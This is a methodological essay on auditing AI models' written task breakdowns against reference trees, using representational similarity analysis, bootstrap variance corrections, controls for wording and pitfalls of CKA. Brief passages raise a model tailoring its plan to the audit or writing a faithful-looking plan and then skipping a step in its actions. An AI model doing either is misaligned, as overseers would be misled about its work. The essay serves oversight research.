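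*Autonomous Data Processing using Meta-Agents* (2026) notes that results vary between runs even when the model's randomness is set to zero, because of how providers process requests on their servers.

Consistency is some evidence of quality. In Yagubyan's study, combinations of model and task with a similarity of at least 0.90 gave correct results 90.2% of the time, compared with 61.2% for the others. But the correlation between consistency and correctness was only 0.32, and a model can be consistent without considering the problem at all, for example by halving every list it is given.

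Repeated plans from one model may not be a good substitute for a panel of human annotators. In *One fish, two fish, but not the whole sea*, Murthy, Ullman and Hu (2024) asked ten small open models which colour they associated with a word and which of two things was more like a third. To simulate different people, they raised the models' randomness or gave them invented personal backgrounds. None of the models came close to the variety found among human participants, and models trained further on human or AI preferences generally showed less variety than those without that training. Ten plans from one model would probably give a narrow, high ceiling that reflects that model's tendencies rather than the range of views on an expert panel.

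Software that reads the plans adds its own variation. *Reasoning Structure of Large Language Models* (2026) reports a test in which a language model extracted a graph of claims from the same piece of reasoning three times. On average, two extractions shared 79% of their claims for text written by DeepSeek V3.2 and 89% for text by Kimi-K2 Thinking. Researchers who use a language model to sort a plan's steps into subtasks should run it several times on the same plan, or they may mistake the model's errors for changes in the plan.

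### Stability within a single representation

*Geometric Stability* (Raju, 2026) proposes a measure that sounds similar to a noise ceiling but concerns a single set of internal activations. An AI model represents each item as a long list of numbers. Raju randomly splits the positions in the list into two halves, builds a dissimilarity matrix from each half, and calculates the Spearman correlation between the two matrices. The stability score is the average correlation over 30 such splits. It is high if either half of the numbers is enough to recover the same pattern of distances.

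A noise ceiling instead compares complete matrices from different people or repeated measurements. Stability can change even when the complete matrix doesn't. In one demonstration, Raju rotated the axes of a representation, which left all distances between items unchanged. The stability score fell from 0.903 to nearly zero, while centered kernel alignment (CKA) between the original and rotated versions was 1.

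A written outline has no such list of numbers to divide, so the measure doesn't apply to it. The measure could be useful when researchers compare an outline with a model's activations and have recorded only some of the units. A low score would indicate that other units might have given a different matrix. It wouldn't show that the model had grouped the steps badly. Raju found that DINOv2, a vision model that performs well on new tasks, was in the least stable quarter of 170 models on five of six datasets.

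## Comparing rival breakdowns and generalising to new tasks

An auditor usually has to choose between breakdowns, for example when two models have planned the same project or a developer wants to know whether a new version of a model plans better than the old one. Shuffling the step names can't show which breakdown is better, because it simulates unrelated plans rather than equally good ones. For the survey, the vaguer plan with two halves and no pairs has a higher Pearson correlation than the plan with b and c swapped (0.91 against 0.87) but a worse p-value (0.029 against 0.016).

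We need statistics to compare the two plans because other annotators might have drawn different reference trees, the list might have contained other steps, and the model might have received another task. If nobody disputed the reference tree and we cared only about these eight steps, we could compare the plans by their scores alone, 0.91 and 0.87.

### Comparing scores annotator by annotator

The simplest test deals only with the annotators. We score both breakdowns against each annotator's tree, subtract one score from the other, and check whether the differences consistently favour one breakdown. With 12 or more people, Nili and colleagues use a signed-rank test, which ranks the differences by size and compares the ranks of the positive and negative ones.

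Suppose breakdown A is the survey's reference tree, breakdown B is the same tree with d and e swapped, and each of twelve annotators draws one or the other. Every annotator then favours one breakdown by 0.81. If ten annotators draw A, p is 0.04. If nine do, p is 0.15, so a nine-to-three majority could easily be luck.

*Alignment of visual brain encoding models with individual perceptual similarity judgments* (2026) uses both kinds of test. It uses signed-rank tests on each participant's scores to compare models, and shuffling only to test whether two tables of similarities between participants are related.

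The signed-rank test treats the steps as fixed, so its result can be badly misleading if the list over-represents one part of the project. Suppose A groups the fieldwork well, B groups the reporting well, and the two are equally good over the whole project. If the list happens to contain more fieldwork steps, A will score higher with nearly every annotator. Recruiting more annotators will make A's advantage look more certain, even though it comes from the choice of steps.

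Schütt and colleagues simulated this situation using pairs of models that were equally good over 1,000 items, and gave each simulated experiment a random subset of the items. When tests accounted only for the variation between people, the false positive rate rose with the number of people and reached 60% with 40 people. When tests also accounted for the choice of items, the rate stayed below the intended 5%.

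### Resampling annotators and steps

To allow for both, Schütt and colleagues use a bootstrap, which imitates a repeat of the study by drawing new samples from the data already collected. For breakdowns, it would work like this:

1. Draw a new panel from the existing annotators at random, with replacement, so that some appear twice and others not at all. Keep the steps as they are and calculate the difference between the average scores of A and B. Repeat this many times and call the variance of the differences V(annotators).
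2. Do the same with the steps, keeping the annotators as they are, to get V(steps).
3. Draw new annotators and new steps together to get V(both).
4. Combine the three variances.

If a step appears twice in a sample, we leave out its distance to its own copy. That distance is zero in every matrix, so including it would raise every breakdown's score.

It would seem natural to use V(both) directly, but it is too large. The true variance of the difference has three parts: A, from the choice of annotators; S, from the choice of steps; and N, from noise, which includes any tendency of particular annotators to disagree about particular steps. Resampling the annotators alone already picks up the noise, and so does resampling the steps alone. Approximately,

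V(annotators) = A + N

V(steps) = S + N

V(both) = A + S + 3N.

The joint bootstrap therefore counts the noise three times. The corrected variance is

V = 2 × (V(annotators) + V(steps)) − V(both),

which comes to A + S + N.

Suppose breakdown A scores 0.06 higher than breakdown B with 20 annotators and 40 steps, and the variance components A, S and N are 0.0001, 0.0004 and 0.0002. V(both) is then 0.0011, which gives a standard error of 0.033. The corrected variance is 0.0007, which gives a standard error of 0.026. Schütt and colleagues divide the difference by the standard error and apply a t-test, with degrees of freedom equal to the smaller sample size minus one, here 19. The ratio must then exceed 2.09 to be significant at the 5% level. It is 1.81 without the correction and 2.27 with it, so the auditor detects the difference only with the correction.

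The short formula is accurate only for large samples. With n annotators and m steps, the full version is

V = n/(n − 1) × V(annotators) + m/(m − 1) × V(steps) − nm/((n − 1)(m − 1)) × (V(both) − V(annotators) − V(steps)).

With three annotators, the first factor is 1.5, so the adjustment matters for a small panel. The estimate can also be too small or even negative by chance, so Schütt and colleagues keep it between the larger of the single-factor variances and V(both).

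The same triple counting occurs outside RSA. Owen and Eckles (2012), in *Bootstrapping data arrays of arbitrary order*, study averages over large tables, such as films rated by viewers. They cite a proof that no resampling method from a very broad class can estimate the variance of such an average without bias. Resampling both films and viewers overestimates it by a factor of up to three. Resampling individual ratings as if they were independent is far worse, and in Netflix data could understate the variance due to differences between films by a factor of about 56,000. An auditor who can't apply the correction should still resample both annotators and steps, and accept that the test will miss some real differences.

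### How many annotators and steps

Schütt and colleagues checked the method on brain scans simulated from one layer of AlexNet, an image-recognition network, to see which layer the analysis would pick. The variance estimates were accurate with at least 20 subjects and 40 items. A wrong layer significantly beat the true one in only 0.3% of simulations, though they note that this figure would have been higher if the rival layers had been more alike. Simulations based on real recordings from people and mice gave similar results.

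With fewer than about 40 items (here, steps), the bootstrap over items overestimated the variance, which makes a test cautious. With very few subjects (here, annotators), the bootstrap over subjects underestimated the variance, which produces false alarms unless the researcher corrects for the sample size.

The survey is much too small for this method. A random draw of eight steps with replacement contains only about five different ones on average, which leaves little of the tree to compare. Splitting the steps more finely doesn't necessarily help. If "write the questions" becomes ten steps, one for each question, every sensible plan will keep them together, so the longer list will add hardly any information. *Do Generative Priors Align with Human Naturalness Perception?* (2026) deals with a similar problem by resampling the upright and inverted versions of a face as one unit. Steps that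 are near copies of each other also need to be resampled as one unit.

Sometimes the steps don't need resampling. Schütt and colleagues mention a study of how the brain represents movements of the five fingers, where there were no other fingers to generalise to. The same applies if a list covers everything a project requires and the auditor cares only about that project. But if another researcher could reasonably have divided the same work into different steps, the result should hold for those too.

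Annotators take the place of subjects when people supply the reference. If the task has a known structure, as in the data structure exercises, repeated runs of the model can replace subjects instead. Two models' runs have no natural pairing, so the researcher should resample each model's runs separately.

A study with several annotators and several runs must not treat every annotator-run pair as an independent observation. Three annotators and ten runs give thirty scores, but still only three opinions about the task. *Extremely coarse learning objectives induce human-aligned representations in AI vision models* (2026) avoids this mistake. It trained each network several times, averaged each of the eight participants' scores across those runs, and then ran a t-test across the participants. For breakdowns, averaging over runs first also avoids resampling runs as a third factor. Owen and Eckles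 calculate that resampling three factors together counts the noise seven times.

### Tasks as the unit of generalisation

Even a perfect comparison on the survey shows only which model planned that survey better. To claim that one model writes better breakdowns in general, we need to compare the models on a sample of tasks. We can't put the steps of several tasks into one large matrix, because there is no meaningful distance between piloting a questionnaire and estimating the cost of a tunnel. Each task therefore needs its own list of steps, reference and score.

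Brain researchers have often neglected to check whether their findings generalise to new stimuli. Westfall, Nichols and Yarkoni (2017) point out in *Fixing the stimulus-as-fixed-effect fallacy in task fMRI* that the usual analyses of brain scans support conclusions only about the exact pictures or words in the experiment.

Leipold, Rao and colleagues (2026), in *Inter-subject correlations and their behavioral associations vary across movies*, show how much a result can vary between stimuli. Using a version of RSA with people as the items, they tested whether people who judged a set of unfamiliar objects similarly also had similar brain activity while watching a film. In 112 people who watched eight short films, the relation appeared in different brain regions for almost every film, and for one film it appeared nowhere. The maps of the effect for different films had an average correlation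 of 0.01. In two other data sets, which used personality instead of the object judgements, the averages were 0.05 and 0.10. Noise in the individual maps probably accounts for some of this disagreement, but a researcher with only one film could not have known that the result might not recur.

AI agents also vary a lot between kinds of task. *Uncovering Robustness Weaknesses in LLM Agents via Persona Evolution with Task-Integrity Constraints* (2026) reports how far its stress test lowered several agents' scores. GPT-5.4 lost 33.7 percentage points on mathematics and 5.8 on banking. The 95% interval for banking ran from a gain of 8.2 points to a loss of 19.9, so the banking tasks alone wouldn't have shown whether the agent had a weakness.

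To compare two models across tasks, a researcher could first describe the population of interest, such as plans for office projects, and draw 30 tasks from it. For each task, the researcher fixes a list of steps and collects references from several annotators. Both models then plan every task five times. The researcher averages over runs and annotators to get one score per model for each task, then subtracts one model's score from the other's. The noise ceiling varies between tasks, but on any given task it is the same for both models.

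The final test uses only the 30 differences. If their mean is 0.06 and their standard deviation is 0.15, the standard error is 0.15/√30, or 0.027. The mean divided by the standard error is 2.19, just above the 2.05 needed for significance. With 20 tasks and the same mean and standard deviation, it would be 1.79, which is too low.

Adding tasks usually helps more than adding annotators or runs to each task. The variance of the differences in this example is 0.0225. Suppose 0.0144 of it comes from real variation between tasks and 0.0081 from noise within them. With 30 tasks, the variance of the mean difference is 0.00075. If extra annotators and runs halved the noise variance, it would fall to 0.00062, while doubling the number of tasks would cut it to 0.00038.

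This calculation assumes that each task has its own annotators. If the same twelve engineers draw the trees for every task, their habits affect all 30 differences, and the t-test will understate how much the result could change with other engineers. In that case, the researcher could use the corrected bootstrap with tasks in place of steps.

Several recent evaluations of AI agents resample whole tasks. *How Do Agent Harnesses Create Value?* (2026) draws tasks with replacement and keeps all the runs of each selected task together. *Certified Selective Automation of LLM Agent Evaluation* (2026) checked this kind of bootstrap in simulations with as few as 20 tasks. On one real data set with many runs per task, treating the runs as independent gave overconfident results. *When Agents Slow Down* (2026) resamples runs but keeps its tasks fixed, and states that its intervals apply only to those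 tasks.

Twenty tasks may still be too few if the models are close or the tasks are varied. Huang (2026), in *How Many Tasks Are Enough for Agent Benchmark Decisions?*, replayed the results of public benchmarks to see how soon a partial run would reliably identify the better of two agents. A partial run had to include every group of tasks, rarely give the wrong answer, and leave at most a quarter of the comparisons undecided. This took 15% of the tasks on AppWorld, a benchmark of everyday app use, but 90% on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of software repairs. Huang studied agreement with the full benchmark, and generalising to tasks outside it is harder still. A pilot study of breakdowns would be worthwhile because it would show how much the differences between models vary from task to task.

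### Tuned distances

So far, the distances have been fixed in advance. A researcher might instead tune them, for example by combining tree distance and path length as

distance = w × tree distance + (1 − w) × path length

and choosing the w that best fits the experts' ratings. The mixture will then fit those ratings better than it would fit new ones. If only breakdown A gets a tuned w, A also has an unfair advantage over B.

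The remedy, as when choosing the nearest of several references, is to score the breakdown on data that played no part in the choice. Schütt and colleagues use a version of this cross-validation in which the test data must come from annotators and steps that were both absent from the data used to choose. They split the steps into two groups if there are fewer than 12, three groups from 12, four from 24 and five from 40. The minimum is six steps, which leaves three in each test group. They admit they chose these numbers ad hoc.

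Splitting the steps into groups leaves most of the distance matrix unused. If we divide forty steps into five groups of eight, each group contains 28 distances, so only 140 of the 780 distances count towards the score. The score then depends on which steps land in the same group, which adds variance. To remove this added variance, Schütt and colleagues use two random splits for each bootstrap sample. If V₁ is the variance with one split and V₂ is the variance when they average over two, the corrected variance is 2V₂ − V₁.

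With many tasks, it is easier to choose w on ten pilot tasks and then use it unchanged for the other tasks and for every model. This keeps all 780 distances in each test matrix, but the conclusions will depend on the pilot tasks used to choose w.

### Many comparisons

Five models give ten pairs to compare. If all five were equally good and the tests were independent, the chance of at least one false alarm at the 5% level would be 40%. *How Do Agent Harnesses Create Value?* uses the Holm correction for its five models. This method sorts the p-values from lowest to highest and compares each with its own threshold. With ten pairs, the lowest must be below 0.05/10, the next below 0.05/9 and so on, and once one fails, all the remaining pairs count as non-significant. This keeps the chance of any false alarm at 5% or less. Nili and colleagues instead control the false discovery rate by default,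 which limits the expected share of false alarms among the significant results. That is reasonable for screening many models, but an auditor whose report will decide which model a company uses should probably prefer the Holm correction because it is stricter.

Strict thresholds also require precise p-values. *Extremely coarse learning objectives* calculates some of its p-values by counting bootstrap samples, and with 1,000 samples the lowest possible value is 2/1001, or 0.002. Twenty models would give 190 pairs, and the Holm correction would require the smallest p-value to be below 0.0003, so no pair could pass. A t-test based on the bootstrap variance doesn't have this limit. The auditor can also reduce the number of tests by comparing each new model only with the one already in use, which takes 19 comparisons instead of 190.

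## Why a high or low score can mislead

An auditor can run all these tests correctly and still misread the score, because the tests show whether it is likely to recur with other annotators, steps or tasks, but not why two matrices agree or disagree. Researchers who compare brains and neural networks have found very different systems with similar matrices, and equivalent systems with different ones. Some of these failures depend on how networks store information and can't affect a written outline, but others apply to outlines almost unchanged.

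### Wording that imitates structure

Dujmović, Bowers and colleagues (2022), in *The pitfalls of measuring representational similarity using representational similarity analysis*, trained image-recognition networks to use a shortcut. They began with a network that sorted ordinary photographs into ten categories, such as dogs and ships, and measured how far apart it placed the categories. They then added a single pixel to every image, in a position that indicated its category. They chose the positions so that the distances between them matched the first network's distances between categories, with a Spearman correlation above 0.90.

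A second network, trained on the altered images, relied entirely on the pixel. It classified images perfectly with the pixel and no better than chance without it. Yet on images with the pixel, the two networks' matrices agreed about as well as those of two normally trained networks. Agreement was much lower on images without the pixel, or when the pixel positions were unrelated to the first network's distances.

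In recordings from the visual cortex of monkeys, too, a network that relied on a small patch in each image matched the monkeys' matrix as well as a normally trained network did.

In their last experiment, Dujmović and colleagues used a cue that may seem less contrived. They based it only on a general hierarchy of categories, instead of fitting it to the matrix it had to match. They placed the pixels for people and animals closer to each other than to those for objects, and the pixels for faces closer to each other than to those for bodies. The resulting network matched human brain scans as well as a normally trained one did. When the pixel positions were random, the match was significantly worse.

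Any cue that follows the same hierarchy as the reference tree will produce a good match. The most obvious cue is wording. Suppose the survey's steps read "write the questions" and "pilot the questions", "choose the recipients" and "invite the recipients", "clean the answers" and "analyse the answers", and "plot the findings" and "describe the findings". A program that pairs steps sharing a word other than "the" will find all four pairs in the reference tree without any information about surveys. It doesn't group those pairs into the tree's two halves, but its correlation with the reference is still 0.80. Eight steps can form four pairs in 105 ways, so p is 1/105, or about 0.01.

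The same program does badly on the original wording of the survey, even though the work is the same. The only informative words that recur there are "write", which links the questions to the report's text, and "draw", which links the sample to the charts. Both links cross the top division, and the correlation is −0.22.

Dujmović and colleagues explain this kind of reversal with two simple formulas. One measures the similarity of two points by the straight-line distance between them, and the other by the angle between their directions from the origin. Clusters around (1, 8) and (8, 1) are far apart and lie in different directions, so the two formulas give similar matrices. Clusters around (1, 1) and (8, 8) are also far apart but lie in the same direction, so the matrices have little in common. A high correlation on the first set of points would therefore be a poor predictor of the correlation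 on the second.

An auditor who only has to divide the checking of this one survey can use a correct grouping however the model found it. But a model that groups steps by their wording may fail on the next project, where the wording may not match the structure.

### Steps that separate the explanations

The best defence is to word the steps so that grouping them by wording gives a different tree from grouping them by structure. In the survey, we could give each step in one half the same verb as a step in the other half: "write the questions" and "write the text"; "check the draft" and "check the answers"; "draw the sample" and "draw the charts"; "run the mailing" and "run the analysis". A plan with the right structure still scores 1, but the word-matching program now scores lower than a random outline would on average.

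| Wording of the steps | Pairs with a word in common | Correlation of the word-matching program |
|---|---|---|
| Same noun within each pair | ab, cd, ef, gh | 0.80 |
| Original | ah, cg | −0.22 |
| Same verb across the two halves | ah, be, cg, df | −0.32 |

Dujmović and colleagues make a similar recommendation for brain research, where experimenters can pick images that rival models respond to differently. They don't reject RSA. Any correct model of a brain region must reproduce the region's matrix, so a poor match can rule a model out. A good match is weaker evidence, because several models may predict the same matrix. RSA is informative when rival explanations predict different matrices, and researchers can often arrange this through their choice of items. Dujmović and colleagues also advise testing on several varied sets of items, since two systems that really are alike should match on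 all of them.

Sometimes the researcher can't choose the steps, for example when auditing a plan for a project already under way. A control matrix can then help by recording how far apart the steps are in some respect that shouldn't count, such as their wording or their position in the list. A study should at least report how well the control matrix matches the reference. If the plan and the wording alone both score 0.80, the plan's score is no evidence of anything beyond word matching.

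Partial correlation, the calculation behind the partial Mantel test, goes further and removes what the control predicts:

partial r = (r₁₂ − r₁₃r₂₃) / √((1 − r₁₃²)(1 − r₂₃²)).

The survey plan with the right pairs but the wrong halves has a correlation of 0.46 with the reference and passes the shuffling test with p = 0.035. If each pair has a noun in common, the plan and the reference both have a correlation of 0.80 with the wording. The partial correlation between the plan and the reference, controlling for wording, is then (0.46 − 0.64)/(1 − 0.64), or −0.5. In that case, the plan's positive score came entirely from pairs that the word-matching program could also find.

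After that correction, with the four pairs fixed, we can join them into halves in only three ways. One has a partial correlation of 1 and the other two have −0.5. So p can't be lower than 1/3, and even a perfect plan can't produce a significant result.

Partial correlation also misses some shortcuts. The program that blindly halves the list still matches the reference tree exactly, so its partial correlation is 1 even if we control for position. Researchers can also control only for cues they have thought of. In a later version of their paper, *Obstacles to inferring mechanistic similarity using Representational Similarity Analysis*, Dujmović and colleagues warn that such corrections may not prevent false conclusions when the cue is unknown.

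Correcting for shared wording can also remove evidence that the model understands the problem. "Write the questions" and "pilot the questions" share a noun because both steps deal with the questions, which is a good reason to group them. With this wording, the control accounts for 64% of the variance in the reference distances, so a low partial correlation doesn't show that the model relied on word matching. Rewording the steps avoids this problem, so researchers should do that whenever they can.

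### Broad divisions that dominate the score

A neural network can use two pieces of information equally well even when one accounts for much more of the variation in its activations. Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024) demonstrated this in *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*. They trained small networks on inputs of 32 zeros and ones to output an easy feature, the value of one particular input, and a hard feature, whether the sum of four other inputs was odd. By the end of training, the networks got both right every time on new data. But in the last layer before the output, the easy feature accounted for much more of the variation in activations. A plot of the two main directions of variation showed two clusters that depended only on the easy feature.

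The network used the hard feature even though it made up a smaller share of the activations. When the researchers shifted the activations along the direction that encoded the hard feature, the network's answer to the hard question flipped, but its answer to the easy one stayed the same.

Learning order explains part of the gap, since training on the hard feature first narrowed it. Rare features also took up less space than common ones. In transformers, the type of network behind most language models, features that appeared later in the output generally took up less space than earlier ones. But in one type of image network, an object's shape took up more space than its colour, although colour was easier to learn. Some training methods also slightly favoured the hard feature when combined with dropout, which randomly disables units during training.

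This imbalance can badly distort RSA. Lampinen and colleagues compared networks that each computed a different pair of features. Two networks that both computed odd-or-even sums scored as less similar to each other than either did to a network that computed only easy features. *Representation biases* (2025) adds that the easy features do affect what a network does, so a match based on them reflects some shared computation. But researchers may overlook the other features unless they already know what to look for.

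An outline has no activations, so this bias can affect a test of breakdowns only if the reference comes from a model's internal states. But tree distances are unbalanced too. In the survey, the split into two halves accounts for 82% of the variance in the reference distances, which is why the vague plan with no pairs has a correlation of 0.91. That split is probably also the easiest part to get right, since most people would separate gathering answers from reporting them.

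To fix this, we can report agreement at each level of the tree. The reference puts 12 pairs of steps in the same half, and 4 of those are also closest pairs. We can count how many of the 12 and how many of the 4 a plan recovers.

| Breakdown | Pearson | Same half (of 12) | Closest pairs (of 4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| b and c swapped | 0.87 | 12 | 2 |
| d and e swapped | 0.19 | 6 | 2 |
| Right pairs, wrong halves | 0.46 | 4 | 4 |
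| Two halves, no pairs | 0.91 | 12 | 0 |
| Average random tree | 0.00 | 5.1 | 0.6 |

The two swaps have very different correlations, but they recover the same number of closest pairs and differ only at the top level. The plan with the right pairs and wrong halves is perfect at the bottom level but worse than the average random tree at the top, and its correlation of 0.46 does not show this difference. An auditor who wants to split the checking between two people should look mainly at the top level. One who wants the person checking the questions to see the pilot results should look at the closest pairs. If a plan has a different shape from the reference, the auditor also needs to count the pairs it wrongly puts together. Otherwise, a plan with all eight steps under one heading would get 12 out of 12 for the halves.

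### Interchangeable steps

The failures so far mostly make a bad match look good, but symmetries in the items can do the opposite. *Stimulus symmetries can confound representational similarity analyses* (Pashakhanloo and Zavatone-Veth, 2026) describes a network that encodes a compass direction with four units, whose preferred directions are spaced 90 degrees apart. Each unit responds most strongly to its preferred direction, more weakly to directions further away, and not at all beyond 90 degrees. If we turn all four preferred directions by the same angle, the responses still identify every compass direction exactly.

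The similarities between responses do change, however. Suppose the inputs are north, east, south and west. If the units are tuned to those four directions, each input activates one unit, and the similarity between north and east is 0. If we turn the units' directions by 45 degrees, each input activates two units equally. North and east then share one active unit, so their similarity rises to 0.5.

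Adding units reduces the effect, and with eight units of the same kind, the similarity varies by only about 0.10. But training sometimes left a network with the equivalent of four units even when it started with fifteen. Pashakhanloo and Zavatone-Veth also trained 1,000 networks to compress and reconstruct rotated copies of one handwritten Japanese character. The further apart two networks' preferred angles were, the lower the centered kernel alignment (CKA) between them, with a correlation of −0.91. The reconstruction error had almost no relation to the angle (0.03), so the networks did the job equally well, but a researcher who saw only the CKA scores might have concluded that they worked differently.

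Pashakhanloo and Zavatone-Veth point out that networks like these are equivalent only for tasks that treat every rotation alike. They also show that subtracting the similarity of the inputs, much as a control matrix would, can't remove the effect in general.

An outline can contain interchangeable steps. Suppose eight customers each need a phone call, and the reference gives the first four calls to one interviewer and the last four to another. There are 35 equally good ways to split the calls evenly. Only one has a correlation of 1 with the reference. Sixteen have a correlation of 0.13 and the other eighteen have −0.17, so a model that makes a sensible but different choice will almost certainly look incompetent.

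The simplest solution is to treat the eight calls as one step. If the list has to keep them separate, perhaps because other steps depend on particular calls, the researcher can swap the labels of interchangeable steps to give the plan its highest possible score. The permutation test must then allow the same swaps in every shuffle, or it will overstate the evidence.

### Different matrices, same results

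Symmetries are a special case of a wider problem, which is that we can infer little about the geometry of a network's activations from its output. In a network with one hidden layer that only multiplies and adds, we can multiply all the weights into one hidden unit by ten and divide all the weights out of it by ten without changing the output for any input. But the distances between the hidden activations will then depend mostly on that one unit.

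Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025), in *Not all solutions are created equal*, worked out how much freedom such networks have. The network computes W₂W₁x, where x is the input and W₁ and W₂ are its two sets of weights. For any invertible matrix Q, the weights QW₁ and W₂Q⁻¹ give the same output. If the columns of X are the inputs, the similarity matrix of the hidden activations changes from

XᵀW₁ᵀW₁X to XᵀW₁ᵀQᵀQW₁X.

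Braun and colleagues illustrated this freedom with a network that had to give each item's position in a hierarchy. They found weights that solved the task perfectly while the hidden activations formed the shape of an elephant. The similarity matrix had a clear structure, but it was unrelated to the hierarchy. They then took a more realistic network, which recognised handwritten digits, and rearranged its activations for 1,024 images into a picture of two elephants without changing how it classified any of the training images.

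Some constraints remove this freedom. The training data fully determine the similarity matrix if the weights are as small as possible overall, or if the network minimises the combined size of its activations and output weights. The second constraint also makes the network as robust as possible to random errors in the weights. In the hierarchy task, both constraints gave matrices that at least partly reflected the hierarchy. Robustness to noisy inputs and good performance on new data didn't guarantee such a matrix.

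RSA therefore reliably indicates what a network computes only when some constraint of this kind applies. Such constraints may be fairly common, because ordinary training tends to favour small weights, and the elephants appeared only when the researchers searched for them. But two networks that compute the same function under different constraints can still have different matrices.

According to the survey *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues, 2023), if two networks give different outputs, their activations must differ in some layer, unless the final layer explains the whole difference. But networks with the same outputs may have quite different activations. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (Almudévar and Ortega, 2026) proves a related result, that representational similarity guarantees functional similarity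 but the reverse doesn't hold.

Almudévar and Ortega's result seems to contradict Braun and colleagues, who show that the same activations can support different functions, but the disagreement comes from the definitions. Almudévar and Ortega call two representations similar if they contain the same information about the input, and they assume that the best possible decoder reads each one. In the networks that Braun and colleagues study, the output weights are part of the network, so two networks can use the same activations differently. A high correlation between distance matrices doesn't guarantee that two representations contain the same information, as the networks that relied on a single pixel show.

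This problem only partly applies to written breakdowns. Parnas's two ways of dividing a program could have produced identical programs, so a low match between two plans doesn't mean their results will differ. But an outline's grouping still matters, because the overseer uses it to divide the checking. A plan that scatters related steps is harder to check even if the finished survey is the same.

### Changing a score on purpose

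Davari, Horoi and colleagues (2022), in *Reliability of CKA as a Similarity Measure in Deep Learning*, studied how far someone could change a CKA score without changing what a network does. They took a copy of a network's activations and moved some of the points a distance c in one direction. The next layer can ignore this shift if its weights don't respond to that direction. But as c grows, the CKA between the original and the copy approaches

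ρ/(1 − ρ) × (m²/s) × √D.

Here ρ is the share of points that stay in place (at most half), m is the distance from their average to the center of the data, s is the average squared distance of all the points from that center, and D is the effective number of dimensions.

Because CKA centers the data, moving every point except one has the same effect as moving only that one in the opposite direction, so the formula also gives the effect of a single outlier. With 10,000 points, 100 effective dimensions and an outlier that started at a typical distance from the center, the limit is about 0.001, even though the other 9,999 points are the same in both sets. Davari and colleagues also developed a general procedure that could raise or lower CKA scores with little effect on the networks' behaviour.

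Later work found other factors that distort the score, and some partial remedies. *Discovering alternative solutions beyond the simplicity bias in recurrent neural networks* (2025) shows that noise irrelevant to the task can hide a match between otherwise identical representations. With enough noise, CKA falls to roughly √(k/P) or less, where k is the number of dimensions in the original representation and P is the number of items. For 10 dimensions and 1,000 items, that is about 0.1. *Contravariance Theory* (2026) attributes low scores between matching networks to differences such as unequal scaling and duplicated or redundant features. It proves that after removing these differences, networks that match exactly by its definition have a perfect CKA score.

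CKA can also be too high, as it was for the survey's d–e swap, because it counts each item's similarity to itself. *From Representations to Computational Trajectories* (2026) reports the same problem with unrelated random activations when there are few items and many dimensions. Bias-corrected CKA largely solves this problem, but it wouldn't remove the effect of an outlier or of unequal scaling.

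A stray step in a written outline is the nearest equivalent to a shift hidden in unused directions, which an outline doesn't have. This leaves aside a model that tailors its plan to the audit. Suppose a plan for the survey is right except that writing the text (h) stands apart from everything else, at height H. If H is 3, the Pearson correlation is 0.81, as it was when we gave the missing pilot a branch of its own. If H is 10, the correlation is only 0.16, and it approaches zero as H grows. H could easily be this large if a researcher measured the heights in hours or money instead of levels. Rank-based scores limit the drop. Under rho-a, the plan scores 0.44 for every H above 3, compared with 0.79 for an exact copy of the reference.

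## Comparing the written breakdown with the model's activations and actions

The scores so far compare a plan only with the task. A model can write a plan that matches the reference exactly, with the pilot under "questionnaire", for instance, and later send out the questions without testing them. To test whether a breakdown is faithful, we also have to compare it with the model's activations and actions as it works on the same steps.

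### One recording per step

To compare the written plan with the model's activations, a researcher has the model work through the eight survey steps, records its activations at each step and calculates the distance between every pair of recordings. This gives 28 distances to compare with the 28 in the written plan's tree.

Language models process text as tokens, which are words or parts of words, and every layer produces a list of numbers for every token, so the researcher has to choose a token and a layer. In *Abstract representational geometry supports inference in large language models*, Zeng and Wang (2026) used the token immediately before the model's response. They analysed the lower, middle and higher layers separately. They skipped the first layer, which mainly encodes the token itself, and the last, which mainly prepares the output.

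The same choice seems sensible for a plan, so the recording for "draw the sample" should come from the last token before the model starts drawing it. Activations recorded at those words in the outline may show only that the model has just written that line. Repeating the recordings in, say, 20 surveys on different subjects would average out the effects of subject matter. If the researcher reports the best of several layers, the permutation test has to account for the selection of that layer.

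Even with the right token, the text can create a match by itself. A model's activations at any token depend on all the text before it, and that text usually includes the plan. Suppose the activations for each step are the sum of three parts: one of length s for the step itself, one of length p for its subheading and one of length m for its main heading. If the parts are all at right angles to one another, the squared distances between steps are

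same pair: 2s²

same half, different pairs: 2s² + 2p²

different halves: 2s² + 2p² + 2m².

When s, p and m are equal, these distances are in the ratio 1:2:3, like the tree distances, so Pearson's r is 1. A model that represented the headings but did not use them would get a perfect score.

The researcher could remove the outline before making the recordings. A match would then show that the model groups the steps this way without a reminder, but a mismatch wouldn't show that it ignores the outline when it has one. The researcher could also replace the headings with arbitrary codes. Zeng and Wang similarly used nonsense words such as "baf" and "zir" as stimuli, so that the model couldn't rely on their meaning. If the codes change from survey to survey, and the researcher measures distances only between recordings from different surveys, a shared code can't make two steps look alike.

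An untrained network is a useful baseline. In *Convergence Without Understanding*, Usama and Chang (2026) gave the same 800 problems to trained language models and to copies with random weights. The untrained networks were more similar to one another (CKA of 0.864) than the trained ones were (0.612), so high similarity need not come from anything the models have learned. For a plan, the researcher could give the same text to an untrained copy of the model and report how well the distances between its activations match the tree.

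### Learned tasks in the brain

The closest precedent for this comparison comes from brain imaging. In *Hierarchical Representation of Multistep Tasks in Multiple-Demand and Default Mode Networks*, Wen, Duncan and Mitchell (2020) taught 42 people six everyday tasks of four steps each, three set in a kitchen and three in a bathroom. The steps for making a stew, for example, were taking food from the fridge, then washing, chopping and cooking the vegetables.

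In the scanner, participants saw the name of a task for one second. They then had to find the right picture in a row of four, three times for each step in turn. The screen showed when a step was complete but not what the next one was, so they had to remember the task's structure.

Six tasks with four steps give 24 patterns of brain activity and a 24 × 24 distance matrix. Wen and colleagues didn't correlate this matrix with a single tree. They used a regression to divide each distance into parts:

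distance = item + room × (different room) + task × (different task) + position × (difference in position).

The brackets for room and task are 1 if the two steps differ in that respect and 0 if they don't. The item term is the distance that would remain between two different steps with the same task and position. No two steps share both, so the regression has to extrapolate. To make the item term meaningful, the researchers calculated every distance across two separate scanning runs, so that noise would average out to zero instead of always adding to the distance, as it ordinarily does.

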